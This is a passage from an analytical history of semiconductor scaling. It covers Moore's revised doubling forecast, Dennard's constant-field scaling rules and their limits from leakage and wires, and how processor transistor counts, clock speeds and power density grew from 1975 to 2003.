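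Other companies did get further. The Computer History Museum holds a memory board that the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation built in 1977 to evaluate Fairchild's 64K CCD chips as a substitute for disks. By Moore's way of counting, each chip had about 130,000 components, four times as many as Intel's 1975 chip, so annual doubling continued for two more years. Moore could exclude the Fairchild chip because CCD memories failed in the market, but the same rule would exclude his own 1975 data point. The 16K DRAM that the chip maker Mostek introduced in 1976, according to the museum, could replace it. Each of its cells had one transistor and one capacitor, so it also had about 32,000 components, but it came a year after Intel's CCD. The end of annual doubling therefore moves by a year or two in either direction, depending on whether one counts CCD memories.

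### Moore's later accounts

Moore told the story of the revision at least three times, always self-deprecatingly. In 1995 he wrote that he had made the forecast with "too much information." In his 2003 talk *No Exponential is Forever*, he said that his data pointed to an immediate change of slope, but that what he saw in the laboratory persuaded him to delay the change in his forecast. In his 2006 chapter he wrote, "I knew too much." In all three accounts, the slope changed at once, in about 1975.

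Moore's 1995 and 2006 accounts differ on what he should have forecast in 1975. In 1995, he drew a trend line from the 1975 memory chip, using the growth rate implied by larger chips and finer circuit lines, and found that it fitted the next twenty years better than doubling every two years. In 2006, he said only that the two-year rate would have been much more accurate if he had started it in 1975. In the 2006 chapter, he also misremembers the chip as a 32-kilobit memory that was nearly ready for production. The 1975 paper describes a 16,384-bit memory with 32,000 components, so he probably confused the number of components with the number of bits.

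Moore's published calculation called for an immediate change only if CCDs were excluded. It allowed for another factor of four from packing, worth nearly five years, but only in circuits that move data in a line, as CCDs do. When CCD memories failed, this allowance no longer applied. Chip makers fell back on DRAM, which was less dense, and probably lost some of the progress already included in the 1975 data point. This would help explain why the slowdown came so abruptly, rather than over several years as might be expected when gains from packing neared their limit.

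Nobody could see the slowdown as it happened. In January 1979, Moore still described annual doubling as the record of the first 15 years or so and expected growth to slow at about that time. He later dated the slowdown to more than three years before that. Leading chips appeared only every year or two, and the data points scattered around the trend line, so a few years of slower growth looked much like a delayed product.

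### How good the method was

Moore was roughly right about the new rate but wrong by about five years about when it would begin. He based the rate on a physical argument about where past growth had come from, and the date on his expectation that particular products would succeed.

Moore's analysis gave a more specific forecast than the general rule that growth rates tend to fall as a technology matures. In 1975 that rule would have correctly predicted a slowdown, but it fits a doubling time of 15 months as well as one of four years. It would also have suggested that every contribution would weaken together, whereas Moore expected area and line width to keep improving at their old rates while the gains from cleverness ran out. In 1995 he found that line widths had stayed almost exactly on their earlier trend and that chip area had fallen only slightly behind. This is better evidence for his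 method than the two-year figure, which was partly a result of rounding.

The method requires a good reason to believe in the ceiling. Moore could not have found the limit from the residual's 16 years of steady growth. He could identify it only because he knew what the residual consisted of and could compare the best existing chip with a fully packed one. The method also requires some confidence that nobody will find another source of growth. Amelio mentions one candidate, storing four levels of charge in each cell instead of two, which would double the bits on a chip without adding a component. No such idea kept annual doubling going, but Moore could not have ruled one out by measuring wasted area.

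Moore's 1975 talk also included a contrasting case, the size of wafers. He noted that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and, partly as a joke, extrapolated their size too. Moore recalled in 2006 that the trend led to a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. The largest wafers in use in 2006 were 300 millimetres across, or about 12 inches. A colleague at Intel doctored a photograph to show the 57-inch version.

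## 1974: Dennard's rules for shrinking transistors

Moore's 1975 forecast depended on lines and gaps getting finer for many more years. Printing finer patterns was not enough, because a transistor no longer switches off properly if designers shorten it and change nothing else. Robert Dennard's group at IBM had already found a way around this, now known as Dennard scaling.

The work began in 1970 as a search for cheaper memory. Dennard's manager, Critchlow (1999), recalled in *MOSFET Scaling* that IBM wanted a chip to fill the gap between magnetic disks, which were cheap but slow, and main memory, which was fast but expensive. The group considered CCDs, but Dennard preferred the one-transistor DRAM cell, which he had invented. The target was a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousand times less than main memory cost at the time. Reaching it would require, among other things, shrinking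 circuit dimensions from 5 micrometres to about 1.

### Why short transistors fail to switch off

Chip makers dope silicon, which means adding small amounts of another element to give it mobile charges. In IBM's transistors, the source and drain contained mobile electrons, while the silicon around them was short of electrons. Where the two kinds of silicon meet, the mobile charges combine, leaving a layer with almost no mobile charge called the depletion region.

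Depletion regions extend into the channel from the source and the drain. The gate controls everything between them in a long channel, but in a short one the two regions begin to merge and the drain voltage interferes with the gate's control. This lowers the voltage at which the transistor turns on, called the threshold voltage, so the transistor may conduct when it should be off. Dennard (1981) recalled that the threshold voltage dropped steeply once the source and drain were less than about 4 micrometres apart. At such short lengths, small errors in printing the channel also cause large differences between transistors.

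The width of a depletion region is approximately

width = √(2εV / qN),

where V is the voltage across the region, N is the doping concentration, and ε and q are constants (the permittivity of silicon and the charge of an electron). The starting point for Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, was a typical commercial transistor with a 5-micrometre channel, up to 15 volts on the drain, and 5 × 10¹⁵ dopant atoms per cubic centimetre. The formula gives a depletion region about 2 micrometres wide at the drain. If the channel were only 1 micrometre long, that region would be twice as long as the channel.

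The remedy is to divide the voltage by some factor κ (the Greek letter kappa) and multiply the doping by κ. In the formula, the quantity under the square root then falls by a factor of κ², so the width falls by a factor of κ. With κ = 5, the drain voltage is 3 volts and the depletion region is about 0.4 micrometres wide, the same fraction of a 1-micrometre channel as before.

### The rules and what follows from them

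Under the rules, designers divide every dimension by κ, including vertical ones such as the thickness of the insulator under the gate. They also divide every voltage by κ, including the threshold voltage, and multiply the doping by κ. An electric field is voltage divided by distance, so the field at each point in the transistor stays the same.

Critchlow and Dennard chose to hold the field constant because a stronger one could damage the insulator and make the transistor less reliable. They also preferred scaling a transistor they understood well to designing a tiny one from scratch. According to Critchlow, Dennard and his colleague Fritz Gaensslen derived the theory within a few days.

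The results follow one from another:

- **Current falls by κ.** With the same field, the gate draws the same charge into each unit of channel area, and the charge moves at the same speed. Current per unit of channel width is therefore unchanged, but the channel is κ times narrower.
- **Capacitance falls by κ.** Capacitance, the charge stored per volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by κ² and thickness by κ.
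- **Delay falls by κ.** A circuit switches when the current I has delivered the charge CV, which takes a time CV/I. Capacitance, voltage and current each fall by κ, so the delay does too.
- **Power per circuit falls by κ².** Power is voltage times current, and both fall by κ.
- **Power density does not change.** Each circuit uses κ² times less power and takes up κ² times less area.

A typical process generation corresponds to a κ of about 1/0.7, or 1.4. The IBM group was aiming for κ = 5.

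| Quantity | Multiplied by | κ = 1.4 | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits per unit area | κ² | 1.96 | 25 |
| Switching speed | κ | 1.4 | 5 |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy per switching event | 1/κ³ | 0.36 | 0.008 |

After one generation, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each about 40 percent faster, so it can perform about 2.7 times as many switching events per second. It draws the same power because each event takes 2.7 times less energy.

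### Checking the result with switching power

Another way to calculate power is to start from the energy of switching. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V takes energy CV² from the supply. Half of it becomes heat during charging and the other half during discharging. A circuit that charges and discharges f times a second therefore uses

P = C × V² × f.

Most circuits on a chip do not switch in every cycle, so P is multiplied by a fraction, which scaling leaves unchanged. Under Dennard's rules, C falls by a factor of κ, V² falls by κ², and f rises by κ, so power per circuit again falls by κ². *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, describes the same balance for a whole chip, where the drop in energy per switching event exactly offsets the increase in the number of gates and their switching speed.

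Voltage affects power the most because it is squared in the formula. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) works through one generation at Intel with and without a voltage reduction. If the voltage falls to 0.7 of its old value, power per circuit is 0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7), or about half, in half the area, so power density stays about the same. If the voltage doesn't change, power per circuit is 0.7 × 1 × (1/0.7), or 1, still in half the area, so power density doubles.

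Critchlow calculates that at constant voltage, power density rises by a factor of κ³, or about 2.7 per generation, which is more than Borkar's figure. The results differ because Borkar assumes that circuits speed up by 43 percent whether or not the voltage is lowered, whereas in Critchlow's idealized calculation the stronger electric field drives more current, so speed rises by a factor of κ². Critchlow notes that the speed gain is smaller in real transistors because charges stop accelerating in strong fields. On either calculation, shrinking transistors without lowering the voltage soon makes a chip too hot.

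### What the rules add to Moore's forecast

Dennard's rules describe what happens to a transistor when its dimensions shrink by a factor of κ, but not how soon manufacturers will be able to shrink it. The Computer History Museum's *1974* is therefore only partly right to credit his paper with giving Moore's law a scientific foundation. Improvements in printing set the pace of shrinking. On Moore's line-width trend, density doubled every 3.2 years, so a generation with κ = 1.4 would take about that long, and scaling alone would make transistors about 11 percent faster each year.

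The rules also cover only one of Moore's three contributions, finer lines and gaps. The other two could have made chips hotter even if a company followed Dennard's rules exactly. A larger chip with the same power density draws more power in total. Removing spare area from a design raises power density, because it fits more circuits into each square millimetre without reducing the power each one uses.

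Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* argues that component counts could not have grown for decades without Dennard's rules, because the chips would eventually have melted. This is reasonable for the first few decades, but "necessary" is too strong, since component counts kept growing after the rules stopped working in the mid-2000s. Chip makers needed some way to limit heat, and Dennard scaling was the one that also made transistors faster.

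### The 1974 test

To test the rules, Dennard and colleagues built two sets of transistors related by κ = 5. The gate insulator was 100 nanometres thick in the large transistors and 20 nanometres thick in the small ones. The team measured how the current through each transistor varied with the drain voltage, and adjusted for differences in channel shape. When they plotted the small transistor's curves with the voltage and current scales reduced by a factor of five, the curves closely matched those of the large one. The small transistor's threshold voltage was also one-fifth of the large one's.

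The match on the current scale was exact, which the team attributed to luck because they did not know the channel length precisely. More accurate comparisons using larger transistors on the same chips showed that the heavier doping reduced mobility, the ease with which charges move through silicon, by about 10 percent. That loss would reduce the speed gain from the predicted factor of 5 to about 4.5.

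The paper compared individual transistors. Its argument about whole circuits was simplified and not backed by measurements, so its most important result, constant power density, was still a prediction. Critchlow describes how the group then shrank an existing 8-kilobit memory design from 3.75 to 1.25 micrometres, in work published in 1975. Existing etching methods could produce single transistors that small, but not the tightly packed structures of a memory, so the group had to develop a new method that removed material straight down without also cutting sideways.

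Other researchers had worked out parts of the theory earlier. The Computer History Museum cites a 1962 analysis by Thomas Stanley of the electronics company RCA, who pointed out that shrinking the printed pattern was especially useful for MOS transistors. Their speed depends on the length of the gate, which lies flat on the chip, whereas the critical dimension of a bipolar transistor is vertical. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of Caltech published an analysis of how small an MOS transistor could be, and projected a 2-volt device with a 0.4-micrometre channel.

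The museum also calls the 1974 paper the first attempt to connect smaller size with the resulting changes in power and speed. Dennard had already presented the rules, including those for circuits and whole chips, at a conference in December 1972, but the conference published only abstracts. Dennard later recalled that many in the audience laughed when he said the transistor needed a 200-ångström insulator, because engineers thought 1,000 ångströms was near the practical minimum. According to Critchlow, commercial transistors of the mid-to-late 1980s were similar to Dennard's small transistor, though they ran at 5 volts.

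### Off-current does not shrink with voltage

Dennard and colleagues also listed properties that did not follow the rules. One was the voltage across a junction between differently doped regions, which exists even when nothing is connected to it and stays roughly constant as the transistor shrinks. The team could compensate by reducing the substrate bias, an extra voltage that designers applied to the underlying silicon. If they reduced it by more than a factor of κ, the total voltage across the depletion region fell by a factor of κ. This works only while there is bias left to remove.

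The transistor's behaviour below the threshold voltage was a harder problem. A transistor does not switch off abruptly at the threshold. The current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops further, so with zero volts on the gate it is

off-current = current at threshold × 10^(−V_t/S),

where V_t is the threshold voltage and S is the change in gate voltage that changes the current tenfold. S, which engineers call the subthreshold slope, depends on how much thermal energy the electrons have. It is therefore proportional to absolute temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not change it. At room temperature it cannot be much less than 60 millivolts in a transistor of this kind, and Borkar assumed 80 millivolts for Intel's transistors in 1999.

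The table applies the 80-millivolt figure to the 2-volt threshold of the original IBM transistor.

| κ | Threshold voltage | Current at threshold, relative to off-current |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 V | 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 0.4 V | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.2 V | about 320 |
| 100 | 0.02 V | about 1.8 |

The first ratio is so large that other sources of leakage would dominate. At κ = 100, the transistor barely works as a switch, because turning it off removes less than half of the current it carries at threshold.

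In 1974 the team worried about leakage mainly in memory, because current leaking through a DRAM cell's transistor drains the charge that stores the bit. In other circuits leakage would mostly waste power, and the amount was then too small to matter. The derivation of constant power density ignores leakage, so it holds only while leakage is a negligible part of total power.

The team considered dividing the temperature by κ, which would make S fall in proportion to the voltages. For κ = 5, that means cooling the chip from about 300 kelvin to 60, or about −213 °C. They noted that cold silicon also has much higher mobility, which would upset the scaling of current, and concluded that designers of room-temperature chips would have to accept S as an exception to the rules. Higher mobility makes transistors faster, however, so it was more a problem for the scaling rules than for cold chips. The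 group later investigated cooling with liquid nitrogen for the extra speed and the sharper switching.

The paper's recommended design already departed from strict scaling. The team used ion implantation, which fires dopant atoms into silicon to a controlled depth, to make the doping heavier near the surface and lighter below. This let them use a 350-ångström insulator, which was easier to make reliably than a 200-ångström one. It also raised the threshold from 0.4 volts to 0.9, which left a safety margin for switching memory cells off. The supply voltage had to rise from 3 volts to 4 to compensate, but the team estimated that power and delay per circuit would be about the same as under strict scaling.

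### Wires do not get faster

Wires were the other exception. A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-section. Length falls by a factor of κ and cross-section by κ², so resistance rises by κ. The time a signal takes to charge the wire is proportional to resistance times capacitance. Capacitance falls by κ, so the charging time stays the same, while transistors get κ times faster. If a wire's delay is originally one-tenth of a transistor's, it is half of the transistor's after a fivefold shrink.

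This calculation assumes that the wire gets shorter along with everything else. A wire that crosses the whole chip stays the same length unless the chip shrinks too. Its resistance rises by a factor of κ² while its capacitance stays about the same, so it becomes κ² times slower in absolute terms. Shrinking circuits to fit more of them on a chip of constant size therefore slows communication across the chip.

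Dennard and colleagues listed two further problems with narrow wires. The voltage lost along a wire stays constant, so its share of the reduced supply voltage grows by a factor of κ. The current per unit of cross-section also rises by a factor of κ, which can make the wire less reliable. They considered these problems minor in the chips of the day but significant at widths of about a micrometre, and suggested wider power lines.

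Engineers had many ways to improve wires. Critchlow's 1999 list includes keeping them thicker than the rules prescribe, adding layers, and replacing aluminium with copper. These remedies required money and design effort, but they relieved the problem for decades. Engineers had far less room to improve the subthreshold slope, S. Better doping could bring S closer to its minimum, but only cooling could lower that minimum in a transistor that works this way.

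### A limit without a date

Dennard and colleagues warned that subthreshold behaviour does not scale and that this matters for memory, but their table of rules still divides every voltage by κ and gives no minimum. It follows from the warning that the threshold voltage, and therefore the supply voltage, must eventually stop falling, but the paper does not state this conclusion. Horowitz and colleagues credit the paper with a broader claim than it makes when they write that it had noted the fundamental problem that not all of a transistor's voltages can scale.

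A reader in 1974 could not have worked out when the limit would arrive, because that depended on how much leakage designers would tolerate and how quickly they lowered the voltage. At the pace of Moore's line-width trend, strict scaling from 1975 would have brought the threshold voltage down to 0.4 volts around 1990 and 0.2 volts around 1996. Designers instead lowered voltages more slowly than dimensions, which postponed the leakage problem but made chips hotter. By 2006, when Dennard, Cai and Kumar reviewed scaling in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, the key dimensions had shrunk roughly a hundredfold, and off-current was preventing further reductions in the threshold voltage.

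## 1975 to 2003: steady doubling and faster-rising clock speeds

Between 1975 and 2003 the number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every two years, and the number on memory chips grew faster. Clock frequency rose much faster than Dennard's rules alone would allow, and the chips produced more heat as a result. During the same years, "Moore's law" came to be popularly quoted as a doubling every 18 months. The industry also began to use it as a plan, so it is hard to tell how much of the forecast's success came from Moore's foresight and how much from companies working to meet it.

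### Components per chip

After CCD memories failed, the chips with the most components were DRAMs, whose capacity quadrupled about every three years, or doubled every 18 months. Starting from the 16K chips of 1976, that schedule gives 64K in 1979, 256K in 1982 and one megabit in about 1985. Not every firm kept to it. Tuomi's critical history, *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, dates Intel's 16K DRAM to 1975 and its 64K chip to 1979, so Intel took two years per doubling. According to Mollick, Japanese companies sold 64K chips almost two years before their American competitors.

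In 1975 Moore forecast "several million components" within ten years, and his chart implied about 5.9 million. The best memories of 1985, one-megabit DRAMs, had about 2.1 million, counting two components per bit as Moore did. They fell short by a factor of almost three, which took a little over two years to make up at the DRAM rate. Moore's unrounded calculation, a doubling every 20.6 months starting immediately, would have given 1.9 million.

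Processors were much further behind. Intel's 386, released in 1986, had about 275,000 transistors, according to Internet News' *Is Moore's Law Headed for Repeal?* (2004). But processors' transistor counts grew steadily. Coding Horror's *Moore's Law in Practical Terms*, a programmer's blog post, compares Intel's processors up to 2006 with a line that starts at the first one's 2,300 transistors and doubles every two years. The table makes the same comparison for a few of them.

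| Year | Intel processor | Transistors | Doubling every two years from 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 4004 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 1986 | 386 | 275,000 | 416,000 |
| 1989 | 486 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 2000 | Pentium 4 | 42 million | 53 million |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 (later version) | 125 million | 213 million |

Every chip is within a factor of two of the line, even after 33 years. On this line, processors reached Moore's figure of 5.9 million in about 1993, eight years later than he projected.

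The choice of processor matters, however. Intel's largest processor of 2004, an Itanium 2 for servers, had 592 million transistors, nearly five times as many as that year's Pentium 4. Most of them were in its nine megabytes of fast on-chip memory, which takes about 450 million at the usual six transistors per bit. A repeated memory cell accounts for the high count, as it did for the CCD in 1975.

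Microprocessor Report (2004), a trade journal, used these chips to test three versions of Moore's law, starting from 50 components in 1965. Doubling every 12 months would have given 27 trillion components by 2004, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. The journal judged the 24-month version the most accurate. Its numbers are less decisive, because the average doubling time since 1965 works out to 22 months for the Pentium 4 and 20 for the Itanium 2. Both averages include ten years of annual doubling, so neither is a good guide to the rate in 2004.

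### Where the 18-month version came from

David House, an Intel executive, took Moore's two-year doubling of transistors and concluded that computer performance would double every 18 months. Moore never forecast an 18-month doubling himself. "House said 18 months, not me," Moore said in a 2003 talk, according to *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003), which puts the actual figure at about 20 months.

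Dennard's rules give one way to derive House's number, although House may have reached it differently. Doubling the transistors every two years gives half a doubling a year. Each process generation also makes transistors about 1.4 times faster, which is half a doubling. If a generation takes three years, that adds a sixth of a doubling a year. The sum is two-thirds of a doubling a year, or one every 18 months.

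Twice as many transistors do less than twice as much work for a single program, contrary to what the calculation assumes. Etiemble (2022), in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*, uses the rule of thumb that a processor core's performance grows with the square root of its area, so doubling the transistors gives only about 1.4 times the performance. House's estimate was still close because clock frequency rose much faster than the calculation assumes.

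*Microprocessor Report* instead attributes the 18-month figure to people averaging Moore's 12 and 24 months. Flamm attributes it to the growth of DRAM, the one product whose component counts did double every 18 months. Tuomi finds the figure applied to transistors in the 1980s, to processor power by the early 1990s and to computing power per dollar later in that decade. House's remark can explain the version about performance and DRAM the version about components, so both explanations may be right. A US government web page, *Extending Moore's Law*, wrongly credits the figure to Moore's 1965 article.

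### Process generations came faster

Chip manufacturing technology advanced faster in the later part of this period. Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, writes that new generations appeared about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and every other year from the mid-1990s.

Density doubles once per generation, so a new generation every three years gives a third of a doubling a year, close to the rate Moore had measured for 1959 to 1975. Larger chips had to supply the rest of his two-year doubling. With a new generation every two years, finer patterns can supply all of it. This mattered because chips could not keep growing, and Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2005 that they had recently stopped. Finer patterns and larger chips were the two remaining contributions in Moore's 1975 analysis. Because the first could make up for the loss of the second,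 the number of transistors per processor could keep growing at roughly the same rate, and a plot of transistor counts would not show the change.

The date of the change to a two-year rhythm depends on the manufacturer. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), part of a shared plan for the industry, dates each generation by when DRAM makers reached volume production with qualified products. They introduced the 350-nanometre generation in 1995, 250 in 1998, 180 in 2000 and 130 in 2002. The first step took three years and the next two took two years each, so for DRAM the two-year rhythm began only in 1998. Intel had a 130-nanometre process in 2001, a year ahead of the memory makers.

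### How fast single programs sped up

The figure of more than 50 percent a year for single-thread performance up to 2004 comes from the National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011), which uses results from SPEC, a standard set of test programs. *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth* (Ekman, Warg and Nilsson, 2004) also uses SPEC's integer programs, but finds that the rate had already dropped to 41 percent a year in 1996. For 1985 to 1996, it confirms the usual estimate, which AnandTech's *The brakes on CPU power* gives as 58 percent.

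The two accounts are compatible because the Council averaged over both periods. Growth of 58 percent a year for eleven years multiplied performance by about 153, and growth of 41 percent a year for the next seven and a half years multiplied it by about 13. The combined factor is roughly 2,000 in 18.5 years, or 51 percent a year. An average above 50 percent is therefore consistent with a slowdown from doubling every 18 months to doubling every 24. By 2004, processors were less than half as fast as they would have been if growth had stayed at 58 percent.

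The size of the slowdown is less certain. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) puts the gain from 1996 to 2004 at a factor of 28, or about 52 percent a year, whereas 41 percent a year for eight years gives a factor of only 16. The gap could come from differences in which machines each analysis counts and how it joins results from successive versions of the tests. There was hardly any slowdown before 2004 if the 52 percent estimate is right, but a real one if growth was 41 percent. Ekman and colleagues also saw signs that growth was still declining.

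By their figures, the 41 percent includes 29 percent annual growth in clock frequency. Faster transistors supplied 20 percent a year, and longer pipelines, explained below, supplied the rest of the clock frequency growth. Dividing 1.41 by 1.29 leaves about 9 percent a year for everything else, mainly more instructions per cycle and better compilers.

| Source of growth, 1996 to 2004 | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
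|---|---|---|
| Faster transistors | 20% | 0.26 |
| Less logic in each clock cycle | 7.5% | 0.10 |
| More work per clock cycle | 9% | 0.13 |
| Total | 41% | 0.50 |

(The last column does not add exactly because of rounding.) Only about half of the improvement in this period came from the transistors themselves.

### Why clocks outran transistors

Under Dennard's rules, each process generation makes circuits about 1.4 times faster, but Horowitz and colleagues found that processors' clock frequency roughly doubled per generation. Etiemble reports that from Intel's 386 in 1986 to its Pentium 4 in 2003, the transistor's channel became 11 times shorter, transistor count and clock frequency each rose 200-fold, and performance rose 1,000-fold. An 11-fold shrink is a little under seven generations, so clock frequency rose about 2.2-fold per generation.

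Strict scaling would have made the clock 11 times faster, which leaves a factor of about 18 to explain. Some of that came from keeping the voltage higher than Dennard prescribed, which speeds up transistors. Much of the rest came from design. Engineers chose transistor sizes more carefully, found faster ways to build each logic function and, above all, lengthened the pipeline.

A pipeline divides the work of executing an instruction into stages, like an assembly line, with a small storage circuit after each stage to hold the intermediate result. While one instruction is in the second stage, the next is in the first. The clock can tick as soon as the slowest stage has finished, so shorter stages allow a faster clock even if the transistors are no better. Each instruction still takes about as long from start to finish, but more instructions finish per second.

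Each doubling of the number of pipeline stages speeds up the clock by a smaller factor, because the storage circuit in each stage adds a fixed delay. Suppose, for illustration, that an instruction needs 10 nanoseconds of logic and each storage circuit adds 0.1 nanoseconds. With ten stages, a cycle takes 1.1 nanoseconds and the clock runs at about 0.9 GHz (billion cycles per second). Twenty stages allow 1.7 GHz, which is 1.8 times as fast, and forty allow 2.9 GHz, another factor of 1.7. The clock can never exceed 10 GHz, however many stages there are, because every cycle includes the 0.1-nanosecond storage delay.

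Programs speed up less than the clock does. Processors predict which way a program will branch to keep the pipeline full. After a wrong prediction, they discard the instructions in progress, and a longer pipeline holds more of them. Memory does not speed up with the clock, so each wait for data lasts more cycles.

Designers could therefore raise clock speeds by lengthening pipelines only up to a limit, much as Moore's early chips had only so much spare area to fill. On Ekman and colleagues' figures, if designers had stopped lengthening pipelines and changed nothing else, clock growth would have fallen from 29 percent a year to the 20 percent that came from faster transistors.

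(A clock that doubles with every two-year generation grows by 41 percent a year, well above their 29 percent. They looked at published results from many manufacturers, some of which already sold processors with faster clocks than Intel's in 1996, so the leading clock had less far to rise. Intel was catching up, and by AnandTech's account it doubled the Pentium 4's clock within two years, to 3.06 GHz in November 2002.)

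### The cost in power

Manufacturers also departed from Dennard's rules on voltage. A chip has to work with the other chips in a machine, and those used 5 volts. According to Horowitz and colleagues, processors stayed at 5 volts through four generations, from 2 micrometres in the early 1980s to 0.5 micrometres in the mid-1990s.

The switch from nMOS to CMOS circuits made this practical. Most chips of the late 1970s used nMOS, in which a logic gate draws current for as long as its output is 0. At a fixed 5 volts, power grew with the number of gates, and the last big nMOS chips used more than 10 watts. CMOS circuits pair each transistor with one of the opposite type, so one of the two is off except while they switch. The peak current is about as large as in nMOS, but it flows for only about a twentieth of each clock cycle. A CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS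 chip.

Manufacturers could make this saving only once. They then began to lower the voltage as features shrank, keeping it at about 10 volts per micrometre of feature size. That gives 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres, 2.5 at 0.25 and 1.3 at 0.13. In the fastest processors, the voltage began to lag behind this trend at 0.18 micrometres.

Power density nevertheless rose about 30-fold, according to Horowitz and colleagues, who attribute the increase mainly to deeper pipelines and other changes that raised performance. The formula for switching power, C × V² × f, gives a rough check. For a given area of chip, capacitance rises by the same factor as feature dimensions shrink, and the clock speed doubles in each of eight generations.

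| Generations | Capacitance per unit area | Voltage squared | Clock | Switch to CMOS | Power density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0.5 micrometres | × 4 | × 1 | × 16 | ÷ 10 | × 6.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.13 micrometres | × 3.8 | ÷ 15 | × 16 | none | × 4 |

The product is about 26. It is this close to 30 partly by luck, because the calculation assumes that the same share of the circuits switches in every cycle and ignores leakage. But it does show how much each factor contributed. Without CMOS, power density would have risen more than 250-fold. Even in the second period, when voltage fell in step with dimensions as Dennard had prescribed, power density quadrupled because clock speeds rose faster than his rules allowed.

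Clock frequencies thus rose up to 2003 partly because designers let chips run hotter. That could continue only until cooling became too expensive, and chips would eventually have reached that limit even if voltages had kept falling.

### Intel's forecast for the year 2000

In 1989 Intel extrapolated twenty years of data to predict that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors on a chip one inch square, run at more than 250 MHz (million cycles per second) and execute more than 750 million instructions per second. Intel's newest processor at the end of 2000, the Pentium 4, had 42 million transistors and ran at 1,500 MHz.

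The transistor forecast was 19 percent too high, which is excellent for a forecast made eleven years ahead. It amounted to doubling the 486's 1.2 million transistors about every two years. However, Intel overestimated the chip's size. The Pentium 4 covered only about a third of a square inch and packed its transistors more than twice as densely as the forecast implied.

The clock forecast for 2000 was too low by a factor of six. It was a sensible extrapolation, since clock speeds had risen from 740 kHz (thousand cycles per second) in 1971 to 25 MHz in 1989, and the same growth rate would have given about 215 MHz in 2000. But clock speeds grew faster in the 1990s, rising about 50-fold while feature size shrank by a factor of 5.6.

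Intel also underestimated performance. The first 486 executed about 20 million instructions per second, so reaching Intel's forecast of 750 million required growth of 39 percent a year. Growth of 50 percent a year, which was typical of the period, would have led to about 1,700 million.

Around 2001, Intel made another prediction, that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. It warned that power would be the obstacle. Processors did pass a billion transistors by 2010, but according to Etiemble, clocks were still at 5 to 6 GHz in 2022. Both times, extrapolation worked for transistor counts but failed for clock frequency, first because frequency growth sped up and then because it stopped.

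### A plan that firms followed

Transistor counts were so predictable partly because companies used Moore's prediction to plan. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because other companies developed the materials and manufacturing equipment for each generation. If a lens maker planned for the next generation in four years and Intel wanted it in two, Intel would have to wait. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and established the national and international roadmaps, which gave every supplier the same dates to aim for.

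Competition hurt firms that fell behind. In DRAM, Mollick writes, production costs fell quickly as a company made more chips, so the first firms to sell a new generation could cut prices early, and latecomers had to match those prices while their own costs were still high. American firms were late with the 64K chip because they tried to introduce techniques for the 256K generation at the same time. Japanese firms mostly improved their 16K designs, and by 1983 they had three-quarters of the world DRAM market. A shared technical problem could delay a whole generation when only a few similar American firms made the leading chips, but this became less likely once firms in two countries were competing with different methods.

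Tuomi rejects the idea that Moore's law drove any of this. In his account, the pace came from unusual economic conditions, in which the industry could count on selling whatever it learned to make. The roadmap's record suggests a position in between. The 1999 roadmap projected the 130-nanometre generation for 2002. The 2001 roadmap moved the date up to 2001, but DRAM makers still reached volume production in 2002. A common schedule could keep companies from waiting for one another, but it could not make the technology ready sooner. Publishing a forecast of annual doubling in 1965 also did not sustain that rate once the spare area on chips ran out.

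### Did people redefine the law to fit?

Mollick's main criticism is that Moore's law looks accurate only because people kept changing it. Moore himself changed it in 1975, from describing the cheapest chips to describing the most complex ones. By the early 1980s people were applying it to DRAM density, and later to processor speed. Tuomi goes further and says that the law "never was valid", because its supporters could choose both the interpretation and the data.

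Some of Mollick's evidence is strong. He points to two popular articles from 1977 by Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore. They reproduced Moore's 1975 graph without the qualification that it showed only the most complex circuits, so readers could take it as a record of chips in general. Moore had plotted nothing between 1965 and 1968, and later explained that few products from those years came near the limit of what was possible. Mollick infers that chips from the gap would have fallen below the line, although he could not find exact counts. But the Fairchild chips from 1966 and 1967 that Laws later identified were almost exactly on the line.

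Mollick also measured the trend himself, using 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and found a doubling every 26 months. He concludes that this is what Moore's law really amounted to in the period. But he measured transistors per square millimetre, and Moore had forecast components per chip. The number of bits per DRAM doubled every 18 months because the chips were also getting larger. (Mollick gives the same growth as 31 percent a year, which matches 26 months only as a continuously compounded rate. The ordinary annual increase is about 36 percent.)

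The criticism is fair for the law as most people quoted it, with an 18-month doubling time applied to whatever was improving. It is weaker for the 1975 forecast, which Moore published before his data showed the slowdown. Its two-year doubling time fit the transistor counts of Intel's processors without later adjustment.

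## 2003 to 2007: the end of rising clock speeds and power scaling

In November 2002 Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.06 GHz, twice the speed of the one it had launched two years earlier. By early 2005 the fastest ran at 3.8 GHz, and Intel had cancelled both a 4 GHz version and its planned successor. Transistor counts kept growing, but supply voltages no longer fell in step with transistor size. Faster transistors therefore made chips hotter, and many chips were already about as hot as cheap cooling allowed.

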